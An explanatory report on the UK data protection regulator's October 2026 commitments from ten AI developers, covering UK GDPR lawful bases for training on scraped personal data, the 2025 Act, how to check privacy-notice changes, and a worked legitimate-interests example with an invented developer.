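# The UK data protection regulator's October 2026 commitments from ten AI developers

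## The announcement of 8 October 2026 and the law behind it

On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, announced that ten developers of large AI models had changed how they handle personal data, or had promised to. It named Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Alongside the announcement it published a report, *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*, which sets out its expectations for companies that train such models on personal data. It also opened a six-week call for evidence on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks and use tools with limited human oversight. The changes followed two years of scrutiny, according to Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026), and the ICO is now monitoring whether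 the companies do what they promised.

### How personal data gets into a model

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. DIGIT explained in *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) that a fairly small number of these models underlie many chatbots and assistants. A regulator can therefore affect many products by dealing with about ten companies.

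To train a text model, developers first collect text, usually as much good text as they can get. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn a run of tokens into a probability for every token that might come next. The training software then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.01 if that probability was 0.99, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its output, which turns the text predictor into a chatbot.

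This procedure does not depend on who wrote a sentence or whom it is about. It takes in personal data because people write about themselves and each other.

Much of it comes from the open web. Developers run crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find, or download archives of pages that somebody else has crawled. They also buy licences to collections from publishers, forums and picture libraries, which contain personal data too. Their own users' chats, uploads and posts can also go into the next model. LinkedIn, the professional networking site, suspended training on its UK members' data in 2024 after the ICO raised concerns. *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training*, by the law firm RPC, lists what the ICO wanted from companies in that position, including simpler ways to object and plain language about how training uses people's data. Non-users, meaning people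 whose data is in a training set though they never used the developer's products, don't have the account and settings page that a LinkedIn member has.

Suppose that in 2015 a woman in Leeds, Ruth, asked on a gardening forum how to keep her allotment going now that multiple sclerosis made it hard to kneel. She signed with her first name and mentioned the street. Some years later a developer's crawler copied the thread. Software removed the menus and adverts, discarded near-duplicates, and filtered for spam and obvious identifiers such as phone numbers. Ruth's post contained no phone number, so it passed the filters and became perhaps 150 tokens in a training set of trillions. Training on them changed the model's parameters by a tiny amount, making Ruth's words slightly more probable. The developer may well have kept its copy of the page too.

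Most often, somebody later asks a chatbot about gardening with a disability and gets advice on raised beds, to which Ruth's thread contributed an amount too small to measure. If dozens of sites had reposted the thread, the model might have memorised it, so that a suitable prompt could make it reproduce pieces of the text, including her sentence with the street in it. A chatbot with web search could also fetch the forum page when someone asks the question, in which case the answer wouldn't come from training. Or the chatbot could produce something false about her. The person reading the answer generally can't tell which of these has happened.

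Ruth's post is a fairly mild case. The ICO has pointed to growing evidence that outsiders can extract training data from models. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports the ICO's warning that such data may include email signatures, passwords and API keys (secret codes that give software access to an account).

### The UK GDPR in outline

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, is the version of the EU's GDPR that the UK kept after Brexit. It governs the processing of personal data and is supplemented by the Data Protection Act 2018. Processing covers practically anything one can do with data, including collecting, filtering, storing and deleting it, so it includes assembling a training set that contains personal data.

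Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Ruth gave no surname, but a neighbour could work out who she is from her first name, street and illness, so her post is very likely personal data. The law still applies even though she posted it on a public forum. If the law excluded public posts, web scraping would hardly be a data protection matter.

The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and answers for it. The forum's operator is the controller for the forum. The developer becomes a controller in its own right once its crawler copies Ruth's post, because it has chosen to use the post for a different purpose. It is harder to determine who is responsible when other companies build products on the model. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the ICO works with other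 UK regulators, addresses one case in *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*. It says a developer that releases a model openly should consider the consequences of having no control over how the model is later used.

Every controller must follow seven principles. It must use data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect data for specific purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones, hold no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and secure, and keep it no longer than necessary. The seventh principle, accountability, requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it follows the other six, so a developer that follows them but keeps no record of doing so is still in breach.

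Several of these principles are hard to apply to training. Ruth posted to get advice about her allotment, and training a language model is a very different purpose. A developer that wants as much text as possible will struggle to show that it holds no more than it needs. Correcting a fact somewhere in billions of parameters is also unlike correcting a row in a database. In a passage quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, the ICO accepts that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance, and it has taken the problem to the government.

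To use personal data lawfully, a controller needs at least one basis from a fixed list, which includes consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation and legitimate interests. A developer has no contract with Ruth and no practical way of asking for her consent. That leaves legitimate interests, which allows a use of data that is needed for a real interest, unless people's own interests and rights outweigh it. The developer is the first to weigh these interests, so the quality of its assessment and whether anyone checks it matter a great deal.

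To process special category data, the controller needs to meet a further condition as well as having a lawful basis. Special category data covers health, religion, ethnicity, politics, sexuality and a few other matters, so it includes Ruth's mention of multiple sclerosis. One of the conditions, which are narrow, is explicit consent. Another applies to data that the person has "manifestly made public", and it's arguable whether a question to fellow gardeners, signed with a first name, meets that test.

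People also have the right to ask a controller what it does with their data, obtain a copy, have it corrected, have it deleted in some circumstances, and object to a use that rests on legitimate interests. The controller normally has a month to respond. Ruth doesn't know to make any of these requests because she has no idea that the developer has her post.

### Developers outside the UK

Most of the ten companies are based in the United States. Cohere is based in Canada, DeepSeek in China, and Stability AI in London. Article 3 of the UK GDPR determines whether the law covers them, regardless of where their servers are.

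If a company has an establishment in the UK, even quite a small office, the law applies to any processing in the context of that office's activities, wherever the computers are. If it has none, the law still applies when it processes the data of people in the UK and the processing relates to offering them goods or services, paid or free, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A developer that markets a chatbot to British customers is offering them a service, so the law applies even if it has no office in the country.

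The law's reach is slightly less clear for people who don't use the service. A developer with no UK office could argue that copying Ruth's post is unrelated to offering her a chatbot, which she may never open. The argument looks weak, because without training there would be no service to offer, and because the courts have not read Article 3 narrowly. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled for the ICO against Clearview AI, a US company with no UK office that had scraped billions of photographs of faces from the web and sold searches of them to law enforcement and security agencies abroad. The tribunal held that Clearview's processing related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. A text model doesn't obviously monitor anyone, so the ruling doesn't settle Ruth's case, but it makes it hard to argue that scraping is beyond the reach of UK law simply because it is done from abroad.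 The question has not stopped any of the ten developers from dealing with the ICO.

### What the 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025 and amended the UK GDPR without replacing it. Most of the remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), and organisations have been required to have a complaints procedure since 19 June 2026.

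The Act contains no general permission to train AI models on personal data. It added a lawful basis, called recognised legitimate interests, that lets a controller use personal data without weighing its interests against those of the people concerned. This basis covers only listed purposes, such as preventing crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people, and training a chatbot is not one of them.

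Section 67, which defines scientific research, is more relevant to training. Data protection law lets controllers reuse data for scientific research more easily, keep it for longer and, in some cases, skip notifying each person. The definition covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial. Critics in Parliament saw this as a loophole, and in a March 2026 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026), one speaker warned of "corporate data mining under the guise of scientific progress".

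A developer can plausibly describe a good part of its work as research, so the worry has some basis, but the research rules permit less than the warning suggests. The developer still needs a lawful basis and must apply safeguards, and the research condition for special category data covers only work in the public interest. Building the next version of a commercial product is also harder to call research than the experiments that come before it.

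The Act also loosened the rules on automated decisions, such as when software turns down a loan application. Those rules cover what organisations do with a model's output, not how the model is trained. They matter here mainly because regulations made in 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, a duty discussed in Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). A court must take such a code into account where it is relevant. The ICO had not yet issued the code in October, and the expectations in its report do not have the same status. They show how the ICO interprets the law, and a developer can still argue that this interpretation is wrong.

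### Why the regulator has two names

Part 6 of the same Act, the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), replaces the Information Commissioner with a body corporate, the Information Commission, which a chair, a chief executive and non-executive directors run together. The Commissioner was a corporation sole, a legal form in which one office-holder is the regulator, and the ICO was the organisation around that person.

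The changeover took a long time. The Commission came into being on 20 August 2025 with the sitting Commissioner, John Edwards, as its first chair, but the regulator's functions stayed with the Commissioner. A minister expected the transfer "later in spring" of 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations*, 2026). In June Edwards resigned amid an independent workplace investigation. The deputy commissioner and chief executive, Paul Arnold, temporarily took on the Commissioner's responsibilities (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, *The ICO at a turning point*). By mid-July the government had appointed seven non-executives, and the Commission was expected to take over "later this year" (Markson, *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs*, 2026).

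Writers in October 2026 had two names for the same regulator. Stan and Poireault used Information Commissioner's Office, as most people still do. The lawyer Alex Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, used Information Commission, and DIGIT combined the two as "Information Commission's Office". The choice makes little legal difference. The ICO explains in *The Information Commission* (2025) that its functions pass to the new body and that references to the Commissioner in UK law will mean the Commission. Supervision of the ten developers also passes to the Commission.

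### The five topics

The ICO had been over some of this ground before. In 2024 it ran a five-part consultation on generative AI, and A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series* lists the parts: purpose limitation, accuracy, who counts as controller along the supply chain, individual rights, and the lawful basis for web scraping. Only individual rights and lawful basis return as headline topics in the October 2026 expectations. Jameson names five:

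- Transparency, which covers what a developer has to tell people about training, including people like Ruth whom it has no ready means of contacting.
- Lawful basis. For scraped data this largely comes down to whether legitimate interests can justify the training and what a developer must write down to show it.
- Individual rights, meaning how someone can see, object to or delete data that has gone into a training set or a model.
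- Whether models themselves contain personal data. If they do, a developer's duties don't end when it deletes the training set, and anyone who receives a copy of the model may take on duties as well.
- Special category data, which Jameson finds perhaps the most interesting of the five, because none of the extra conditions in the GDPR fits model development neatly and yet broad collection is likely to sweep such data in.

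## How the ICO supervised the developers and what they promised

The ICO put general questions to the whole industry before it supervised any fixed group of developers. According to the *Information Commissioner's Office response to the consultation series on generative AI*, the regulator published questions for developers and deployers in April 2023 and opened a five-part consultation in January 2024, which received more than 200 useful responses. The ICO's executive director of regulatory risk announced the outcome that December in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024), and reported "a serious lack of transparency" in the industry, above all about training data.

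A regulator can't learn much about any one company from a consultation. Companies describe their practices in whatever terms suit them, and the regulator responds with a view of the law addressed to everyone. To find out whether Apple complies, someone has to read its documents.

### From the 2025 strategy to the 2026 report

In June 2025 the ICO published an AI and biometrics strategy that focused on the training of foundation models, automated decisions in recruitment and public services, and police use of facial recognition. The ICO promised to set clear expectations for protecting the personal data used to train foundation models. It did so in October 2026, presumably drawing on what it had learned from supervising the developers in the meantime.

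Stan says that the ICO set up the programme in 2025 and that the changes followed two years of scrutiny, but the programme can't have run for two years. It was at most 21 months old when the ICO announced the results, or 16 months old if it began with the strategy in June 2025. The two years most likely count from autumn 2024, when the ICO was finishing its consultation and LinkedIn had just suspended training on its UK members' data. So the ICO was already pressing some companies in 2024 and started supervising a chosen group in 2025.

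By January 2026, the ICO's engagement had already led to changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, according to its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026). The ICO said the changes would benefit the people in the UK who use AI, which it estimated at 18 million, a figure that excludes non-users like Ruth.

In January 2026 the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary asked the ICO for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation, building on its earlier commitments on economic growth. The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May, describing its work under the strategy as "providing regulatory certainty and improving standards". The phrase "regulatory certainty" is also in the full title of the October report. The ICO was trying both to make developers comply and to give them certainty about the rules, and the ministers' letter was mostly about certainty.

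### Eleven companies, then ten

The ICO chose 11 companies. Stan lists the criteria as the risk of breaking the rules, UK market share and the use of higher-risk training data. The press usually refers to ten of the biggest developers, which is slightly misleading because only market share concerns size.

Market share is easy to defend as a criterion, because when a company has millions of British users, both a breach and a better form or notice affect more people. It works less well for training data, because a developer with few British customers can scrape as much of the British web as one with many, and Ruth's post ends up in the training set either way. Looking at higher-risk data partly corrects for this, since it can bring in a company with few customers whose training set contains, for instance, medical discussions, photographs of faces or children's posts. Cohere, which sells mainly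 to businesses, and Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, were probably chosen for something other than their share of the consumer market.

The risk of a developer breaking the rules is harder to judge because the ICO had to estimate it before reading most of the documents that would reveal it. It could base its estimate on complaints, published notices and its earlier dealings with the developer.

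The list of 11 companies leaves out Mistral, a French developer, and Alibaba, whose Qwen models anyone can download. The law still applies to their training where they fall within its scope, but neither has made any promises under this programme.

The eleventh company was Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation into Grok, which was still under way in October. The remaining ten companies all made or promised changes, but they exclude the company that had worried the ICO enough for a formal investigation, so it is fairer to describe the result as ten out of eleven.

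### What the ICO asked to see

According to Poireault, the ICO says developers that train on personal data must identify a lawful basis, provide meaningful transparency, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that they have safeguards that "materially reduce risk". The last requirement means that developers have to produce evidence that their safeguards work.

A controller should already have documents that address each demand. For a lawful basis, the main document is the legitimate interests assessment (LIA), a written test of purpose, necessity and balance that supports a claim of legitimate interests. For transparency it is the privacy notice, and for rights it is the request form and the internal procedure for handling requests. For safeguards, a regulator would want test results and the data protection impact assessment, a written study of risks that the law requires before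 any high-risk use of personal data.

In supervision of this kind, the regulator asks for such documents, sends back questions and says where it thinks the documents fall short. The ICO can serve an information notice, a legal order that compels a company to answer, but neither Poireault nor Privacy Laws & Business mentions one in connection with the ten. The exchange went beyond published policies in at least one case. Apple's promises include additions to its LIA, an internal document, and the ICO could hardly have settled on additions without knowing what the LIA lacked.

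### What the ten companies changed or promised

The ICO says the ten developers "have made, or committed to make" changes. DIGIT describes these as clearer information, stronger mechanisms for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business gives individual details for Anthropic and Apple but only names the other eight.

| Developer | Change | State in October 2026 | Can an outsider check it? |
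|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its privacy policy for non-users explains the distinct purposes of using personal data across model development | Apparently made | Yes, by comparing versions |
| Apple | Its privacy documentation will include the purposes of using training data, safety measures and exclusion filters | Promised | Yes, once Apple publishes it |
| Apple | Its LIA will include the same details | Promised | No, unless Apple publishes the LIA |
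| Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI | No individual details in trade press accounts | Made or promised | Only in part |

It is unclear whether all eight companies have completed their changes. Privacy Laws & Business lists them as companies that "have made changes", but the ICO's wording also covers promises to make changes.

Both detailed examples are changes to documents. Anthropic is explaining its purposes better, and Apple will describe its purposes, safety measures and filters. Neither change, as described, involves collecting less data or training on different data. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in remarks quoted by DIGIT that the commitments will help people "better understand and control" how companies use their data. The two examples support the claim about understanding, but control would have to come from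 the stronger rights mechanisms, which neither example includes.

Changes to documents can still affect practice. To write down what an exclusion filter removes, Apple's staff have to find out what it removes, and a written description makes a weak filter easier to notice. Listing purposes separately has a similar effect. A developer that says it uses web data "to develop our models" has one broad purpose to justify. If it instead lists building training sets, training and safety testing, a regulator can ask whether each purpose requires Ruth's post.

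### Comparing two versions of a privacy notice

Anyone can check a promise about a published notice, with free tools and perhaps an hour to spare.

It helps to write down what would count as delivery before reading the new policy. "Explains its purposes more clearly" is too loose a test, because almost any rewrite would pass. For Anthropic, a usable test is whether the current policy gives separate purposes for separate stages of development and the policy from before the programme combined them.

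The next step is to find the older version. Some developers keep an archive of past policies, but the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves dated copies of web pages, is better evidence because a company can edit a page without changing the effective date at the top. A sensible baseline for this programme is a copy from late 2024, because a developer could have made its change at any time after the ICO first got in touch. Developers often publish different notices for Britain and the United States, so it's worth checking that both copies are the British one. A text comparison program will then mark every word the company added or deleted.

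Suppose Tarnside, an invented developer, has a privacy notice for non-users, and the copies from November 2024 and September 2026 differ in four places.

| Subject | November 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | "We use public web pages to develop and improve our models." | "We use public web pages to build training sets, to train our models and to test them for safety." |
| Filters | "We take steps to reduce personal data." | "Before training, we exclude sites that mainly publish personal details, and we delete phone and bank numbers." |
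| Objections | "Email us to object." | "Complete our form and attach a model output that contains your data." |
| Postal address | Old office | New office |

The new address doesn't matter. The new wording on purposes is an improvement and resembles the change at Anthropic. The old sentence didn't make clear whether safety testing was one of the purposes. But if Tarnside still makes a single claim of legitimate interests for all its purposes further down the page, it has separated them without justifying each one, and a careful checker would record the change as half done.

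The new sentence about filters is specific enough for someone to prove Tarnside wrong if it isn't true, whereas the old one would have been true of a company that deleted a single phone number. Ruth can also tell from it, though it won't reassure her, that her post and its mention of multiple sclerosis would pass the filters, because a gardening forum doesn't mainly publish personal details and the post contains no phone number.

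The objection form is worse for Ruth than the email address, though it looks like a stronger way to exercise a right and a press summary might well describe it that way. She would have to get the model to reproduce her own post, which it very likely can't do even though Tarnside trained on it. The comparison program marks this passage as changed but doesn't show that it changed for the worse. A reader has to follow one person through the procedure to see that.

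Copies from in between show when a change happened. If the archive holds 15 of them, a reader can find the first one that contains the new sentence in four checks. The reader opens the middle copy, looks for the sentence, and keeps halving the range that remains.

If the sentence on purposes first appears in February 2026, the timing is consistent with pressure from the ICO but doesn't prove it. Jameson notes that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, has considered several of the same issues, and a company may well publish a single notice for Britain and the EU. The new duty to have a complaints procedure has probably prompted edits as well. British pressure becomes a more likely explanation if the new sentence appears only in the developer's British notice and not in its American one.

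For Apple, it would be useful to save copies of the current documents and check them again every few months. "Privacy documentation" could mean Apple's main privacy policy, its pages about Apple Intelligence (its set of AI features) or its page about Applebot (its web crawler), so it makes sense to save all of them. The baseline for the filters is Apple's statement from June 2024, when it introduced its foundation models, that it removes details such as social security and credit card numbers from public web data. A privacy notice that named the sites or kinds of page Apple leaves out would add new information, whereas repeating the 2024 statement would add little, particularly for British readers, who don't have social security numbers.

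Even a perfect privacy notice only describes what a company says it does. It is still some evidence of what the company does, because regulators may act against a company that publishes a false one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has brought many cases over untrue privacy policies.

### Promises that outsiders can't check

Outsiders can't check what Apple promised about its LIA, because the law doesn't require companies to publish LIAs and developers seldom do. Apple could rewrite the document thoroughly or add two sentences, and only Apple and the ICO would know which. This is a serious gap, because the LIA is where a developer argues that its interest in training outweighs the interests of people like Ruth.

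A freedom of information request to the ICO probably won't produce the document. Section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence for ICO staff to disclose, without lawful authority, non-public information about an identifiable business that they obtained through their work. A request that asks only whether the ICO regards the change as complete may have a better chance. Ruth could also write to Apple. If Apple holds her data, she is entitled to know which legitimate interests it relies on. She can also ask for a summary of how it weighed those interests against hers, though Apple does not have to hand over the assessment itself.

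The promised "tougher assessments of safeguards" raise the same difficulty, because the assessments are internal and outsiders have no measure of how tough they are. Researchers can test whether a model reproduces personal data, which gives some evidence about its safeguards, but a good result could come from a safeguard the developer already had before the ICO asked about it.

Stronger rights mechanisms are much easier to check because people can use them. Someone can send a developer an objection, keep the reply, and send another objection a year later. If several people in different positions do this, including some non-users, the replies will be more informative than the wording of the form.

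For the eight companies without individual details, the first problem is finding out exactly what they promised. Comparing Google's notices from 2024 and 2026 would show what changed, but not whether Google kept its commitment, unless the wording of that commitment is known. Readers can look for the wording in the ICO's report first, then ask the company. The ICO has sometimes made such checks easier. In 2018 WhatsApp signed an undertaking not to share personal data with its parent company, Facebook, until the two had dealt with data protection concerns. The ICO published the undertaking, so anyone could compare WhatsApp's conduct with the exact wording. By contrast, Privacy Laws & Business summarises Apple's promise in a sentence and two short bullet points.

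### Monitoring and deadlines

The ICO is monitoring the developers' progress, but neither Poireault nor Privacy Laws & Business gives a deadline for any company or a date for a progress report. The only upcoming date in either account is 20 November 2026, when the call for evidence on AI agents closes, and it is unrelated to the promises.

The lack of a deadline matters most for Apple, whose promise was clearly still pending in October. If Apple has not updated its documents by October 2027, the ICO could still truthfully say it is monitoring progress. A regulator may have good reasons to be flexible, since a developer might need to change its filters before it can describe them. But a company could still announce a target date and explain any delay, so that outsiders would know when to check.

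Neither account quotes any of the ten developers. The public therefore knows about the promises mainly through the regulator, which has an interest in presenting its programme as a success, though its description may still be accurate. Apple would find it harder to go back on a promise it had stated publicly itself.

The ICO may also come to expect more of developers while it is monitoring them. Privacy Laws & Business quotes the ICO as saying it expects privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a developer use data while exposing less about individuals, to "continue to mature". A filter that satisfies the ICO in 2026 may look inadequate in 2028, so a developer could do everything it promised and still fall short.

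The ICO can't enforce the developers' promises directly. To act against a developer that breaks one, it has to show that the developer broke data protection law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had a more formal arrangement in 2022, when Google gave it legally binding commitments about replacing advertising cookies in the Chrome browser. The CMA published the text, an independent trustee helped to monitor the commitments, and Google had to report regularly on its progress.

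The ICO says it will intervene where organisations "expose people to avoidable harm or proceed without adequate safeguards", Poireault reports. A late update to a privacy document doesn't obviously fit either description, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that delayed one.

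## Justifying the use of personal data for training

The UK GDPR has offered seven lawful bases since February 2026, as A&O Shearman's *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest* explains. Four of them don't suit a developer that trains on scraped pages. The legal obligation and vital interests bases don't apply, because no law requires a developer to build a chatbot and training one doesn't protect anyone's life. The public task basis is for bodies with official functions, and recognised legitimate interests, which the 2025 Act added, doesn't cover training. That leaves consent, contract and ordinary legitimate interests.

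Consent has to be informed and specific, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. To ask Ruth for consent, a developer would first have to work out who wrote the gardening post and find an address for her, which means collecting more about her than the post contains. It would have to do the same for anyone else the thread mentions. If she agreed and later changed her mind, the developer could drop her page from the next training set but couldn't easily remove its effect from a finished model. Consent works better when people supply data for the purpose, as paid writers and users who switch on a setting do.

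The contract basis covers only what a controller needs to do under a contract with the person concerned, and Ruth's agreement was with the forum. The basis is narrow even for a chatbot's own users, because the developer can answer a user's question without training a later model on it. A developer that buys a licence to the thread from the forum's operator settles the copyright issue but still needs its own lawful basis for using the personal data in it.

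The ICO has also concluded that legitimate interests is likely to be the only basis for scraped data, according to the law firm EM Law (2026). Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, says developers could find this basis difficult to satisfy.

### The December 2024 response and the October 2026 report

When the ICO opened its consultation in January 2024, it said it understood that most generative AI training was possible only with the volume of text that large-scale scraping provides. A developer could reasonably take this to mean the regulator had conceded that scraping was necessary.

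The ICO had dropped this concession by December. Respondents had told it about other ways of getting data, such as licensing it from publishers who collect it from people openly. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*, these submissions seem to have influenced the regulator a good deal, and it now expects developers to produce evidence that the alternatives are unsuitable. The ICO also reported that it had received minimal evidence of measures that would protect people who don't know that a developer has scraped their data. It concluded that developers may struggle to pass the balancing test in practice. Almond linked this to transparency, saying that a developer that tells people little will find it hard to rely on legitimate interests.

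EM Law wrote in May 2026 that the ICO's position had seemingly not changed since the consultation began, while Slaughter and May called it more robust. The two firms are probably describing different parts of the position. The ICO kept the same answer on which lawful basis applies but changed what a developer has to prove to use it.

In 2024 the ICO wanted developers to show that their transparency measures work, as Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025) explains. Under the October 2026 report, they must also show that their safeguards materially reduce risk.

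Neither Poireault nor Privacy Laws & Business breaks down the ICO's findings on LIAs by test. The best clue in either account is Apple's promise to add its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its LIA, which suggests that the ICO found the document thin on all three. Apple is unlikely to be the only company with poor documentation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees many of the same companies, and its account of five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has a separate chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls.

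### The purpose test

An LIA has three parts, and a developer has to pass all of them. In the first, the developer names the interest it is pursuing. That interest can be purely commercial, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in October 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors. British courts don't have to follow that ruling but may take it into account.

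Respondents to the ICO's consultation proposed various interests that could justify training on personal data, but the regulator found them too vague. It replied that developers should identify specific and clear interests, even if other companies will later use the model in many different ways, A&O Shearman reports. An interest such as "advancing AI for the benefit of society" is so broad that a developer could use it to justify training on any dataset.

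In its March 2024 consultation response, the law firm Cripps proposed new ICO guidance that would no longer require generative AI developers to identify a specific benefit. The proposal has some merit, because the developer of a general-purpose model in 2022 could hardly have listed what people would be doing with it in 2026.

But the other two tests depend on the first. Whether Tarnside, the invented developer with the privacy notice, needs gardening forums depends on what it is trying to build. It could run an experiment to see whether an assistant that answers everyday questions in English needs the forums, but nobody can say whether leaving them out would defeat a purpose like "innovation". A developer also knows more at the time of training than Cripps's proposal implies, including which languages and abilities it is aiming for, whether it will sell access or give the model away, and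 roughly who its customers are. It can state those things in its LIA and leave unforeseen uses to whoever thinks of them, who will need their own lawful basis.

### The necessity test

In the second part, the developer shows that this personal data is necessary for the purpose it has named. The data must be more than useful, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2013, in a case about South Lanarkshire Council, that "necessary" in data protection law means reasonably necessary rather than absolutely or strictly necessary. If a less intrusive method would achieve the purpose about as well, the developer has to use it.

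Developers have tended to treat this as a question about scraping in general, and the ICO somewhat encouraged this in its 2024 response. The law firm Cooley objected that the market for licensed training data is still young, and that it was unclear why the ICO thought such limited data would be enough for the latest models. The objection seems right, though limited. Nobody has shown that a developer could train a leading general-purpose model on licensed text alone, and licensed text is less intrusive only if the publisher told people how their words would be used.

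But even if a developer shows that it needs web data, it hasn't shown that it needs every kind of page. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the board put out for consultation in July, lists steps a developer can take to limit what it collects and keeps. Before collecting anything, it can set precise criteria, filter out categories of data, and skip sites that structurally contain certain types of data or that clearly oppose scraping. It can also consider synthetic data, which is text generated by software. After collection, it can delete data with a recognisable format, such as bank card numbers, or replace names with stand-ins. The guidelines don't bind British developers, but each step is a less intrusive alternative, so a British LIA should explain why the developer did or didn't take it.

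### A worked example with five billion pages

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose Tarnside has scraped 5 billion pages and 20% of them, or 1 billion, contain personal data. It considers leaving out three kinds of site:

- Forums, which account for 450 million of the pages with personal data.
- People-search sites, which compile named people's addresses, ages and relatives, and account for 100 million.
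- Children's sites, which account for 50 million.

Together these make up 60% of the pages with personal data, so excluding them leaves 400 million such pages. Tarnside also loses some harmless text, say 300 million forum pages on topics such as carburettors. The set shrinks from 5 billion pages to 4.1 billion, and the share with personal data falls from 20% to just under 10%.

To find out how the loss affects the model, Tarnside trains small trial models on each set and tests them on the same 1,000 questions. Every trial model trains on the same number of tokens, so those with fewer pages train on some of them more often. This repetition does little harm. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can train on the same text about four times and perform almost as well as it would with fresh text. Tarnside also repeats each trial from several random starting points and finds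 that scores on the same set vary by about half a percentage point.

| Training set | Pages with personal data | Score if the loss is small | Score if the loss is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 billion | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Without the three kinds of site | 400 million | 79.7% | 72.0% |
| Forums restored, with names, usernames and places replaced | 850 million | No need to test | 79.4% |

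If the score falls from 80.0% to 79.7%, the difference is smaller than the variation between identical trials. Tarnside then can't say that it needs the 600 million pages, because it has an alternative that works as well and involves far fewer people. It has to leave those pages out, including Ruth's forum post.

A fall to 72.0% supports Tarnside's claim that something in those pages matters, but not yet its case for using all of them. Tarnside still has to establish which pages the model was learning from and whether the names in them contributed. In the third trial, Tarnside restores the forums with stand-ins for names, usernames and places, and recovers nearly all of the loss. It therefore did not need the people-search sites, the children's sites or a record of who said what on the forums. Ruth's post stays in the training set without her name or street. It still mentions multiple sclerosis,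 and someone who knows her allotment might recognise her, so the altered pages appear in the table as containing personal data.

A fall of two points would be harder to deal with. The law doesn't specify how much loss of privacy a gain in test scores justifies, and a reasonable developer and a reasonable regulator could disagree about whether 78% is about as good as 80%. The developer should acknowledge that doubt in the LIA and account for it in the balancing test, where the size of the benefit matters.

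This kind of trial is limited because results from small models don't always hold for large ones, particularly for rare knowledge, and because the developer chooses the test. If Tarnside wanted to keep the forums, it could write a test full of questions that can be answered only from forums. A regulator should ask which test the developer chose before it saw the scores.

The trial also has to work with categories of pages, because necessity can't be judged one page at a time. Removing Ruth's post alone would change no score, so she could say it was never necessary. Everyone else with personal data in the set could say the same, and if they were all right, Tarnside would have no training set. A developer can't answer this by pointing to the value of the whole set, since that would justify including anything. Categories such as forums or children's sites are a workable middle level, and a crawler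 can exclude them.

### The balancing test

In the last part of the test, the developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. If theirs outweigh the developer's, the use fails the test, even if it is real and necessary. The law calls for particular care when those people are children.

People's reasonable expectations matter a lot. Ruth expected gardeners to read her post, and perhaps search engines to list it, but in 2015 she had no reason to expect that a company would train a language model on it. Somebody posting in 2026 has probably heard that AI companies scrape the web. If developers use that awareness to justify scraping, their argument is somewhat circular, because people expect scraping largely because companies scraped without asking. The argument also doesn't apply to older posts. A new privacy notice can't change what Ruth expected when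 she wrote, and she is unlikely to read it.

A developer also has to consider how likely harm is and how bad it would be, both of which vary from person to person. Someone who has moved to escape a violent ex-partner, and whose new address is on a people-search site, faces a greater risk than someone who wrote a product review. Because the chance of harm is tiny for nearly everyone in Tarnside's training set, an LIA that only covers "individuals" in general will overlook the few people at greater risk and conclude that the impact is small. In a good assessment, the developer divides people into groups with similar risks and considers each group separately. Tarnside might find that the balance favours using news reports about public officials but not children's homework pages, whatever the trials showed about test scores.

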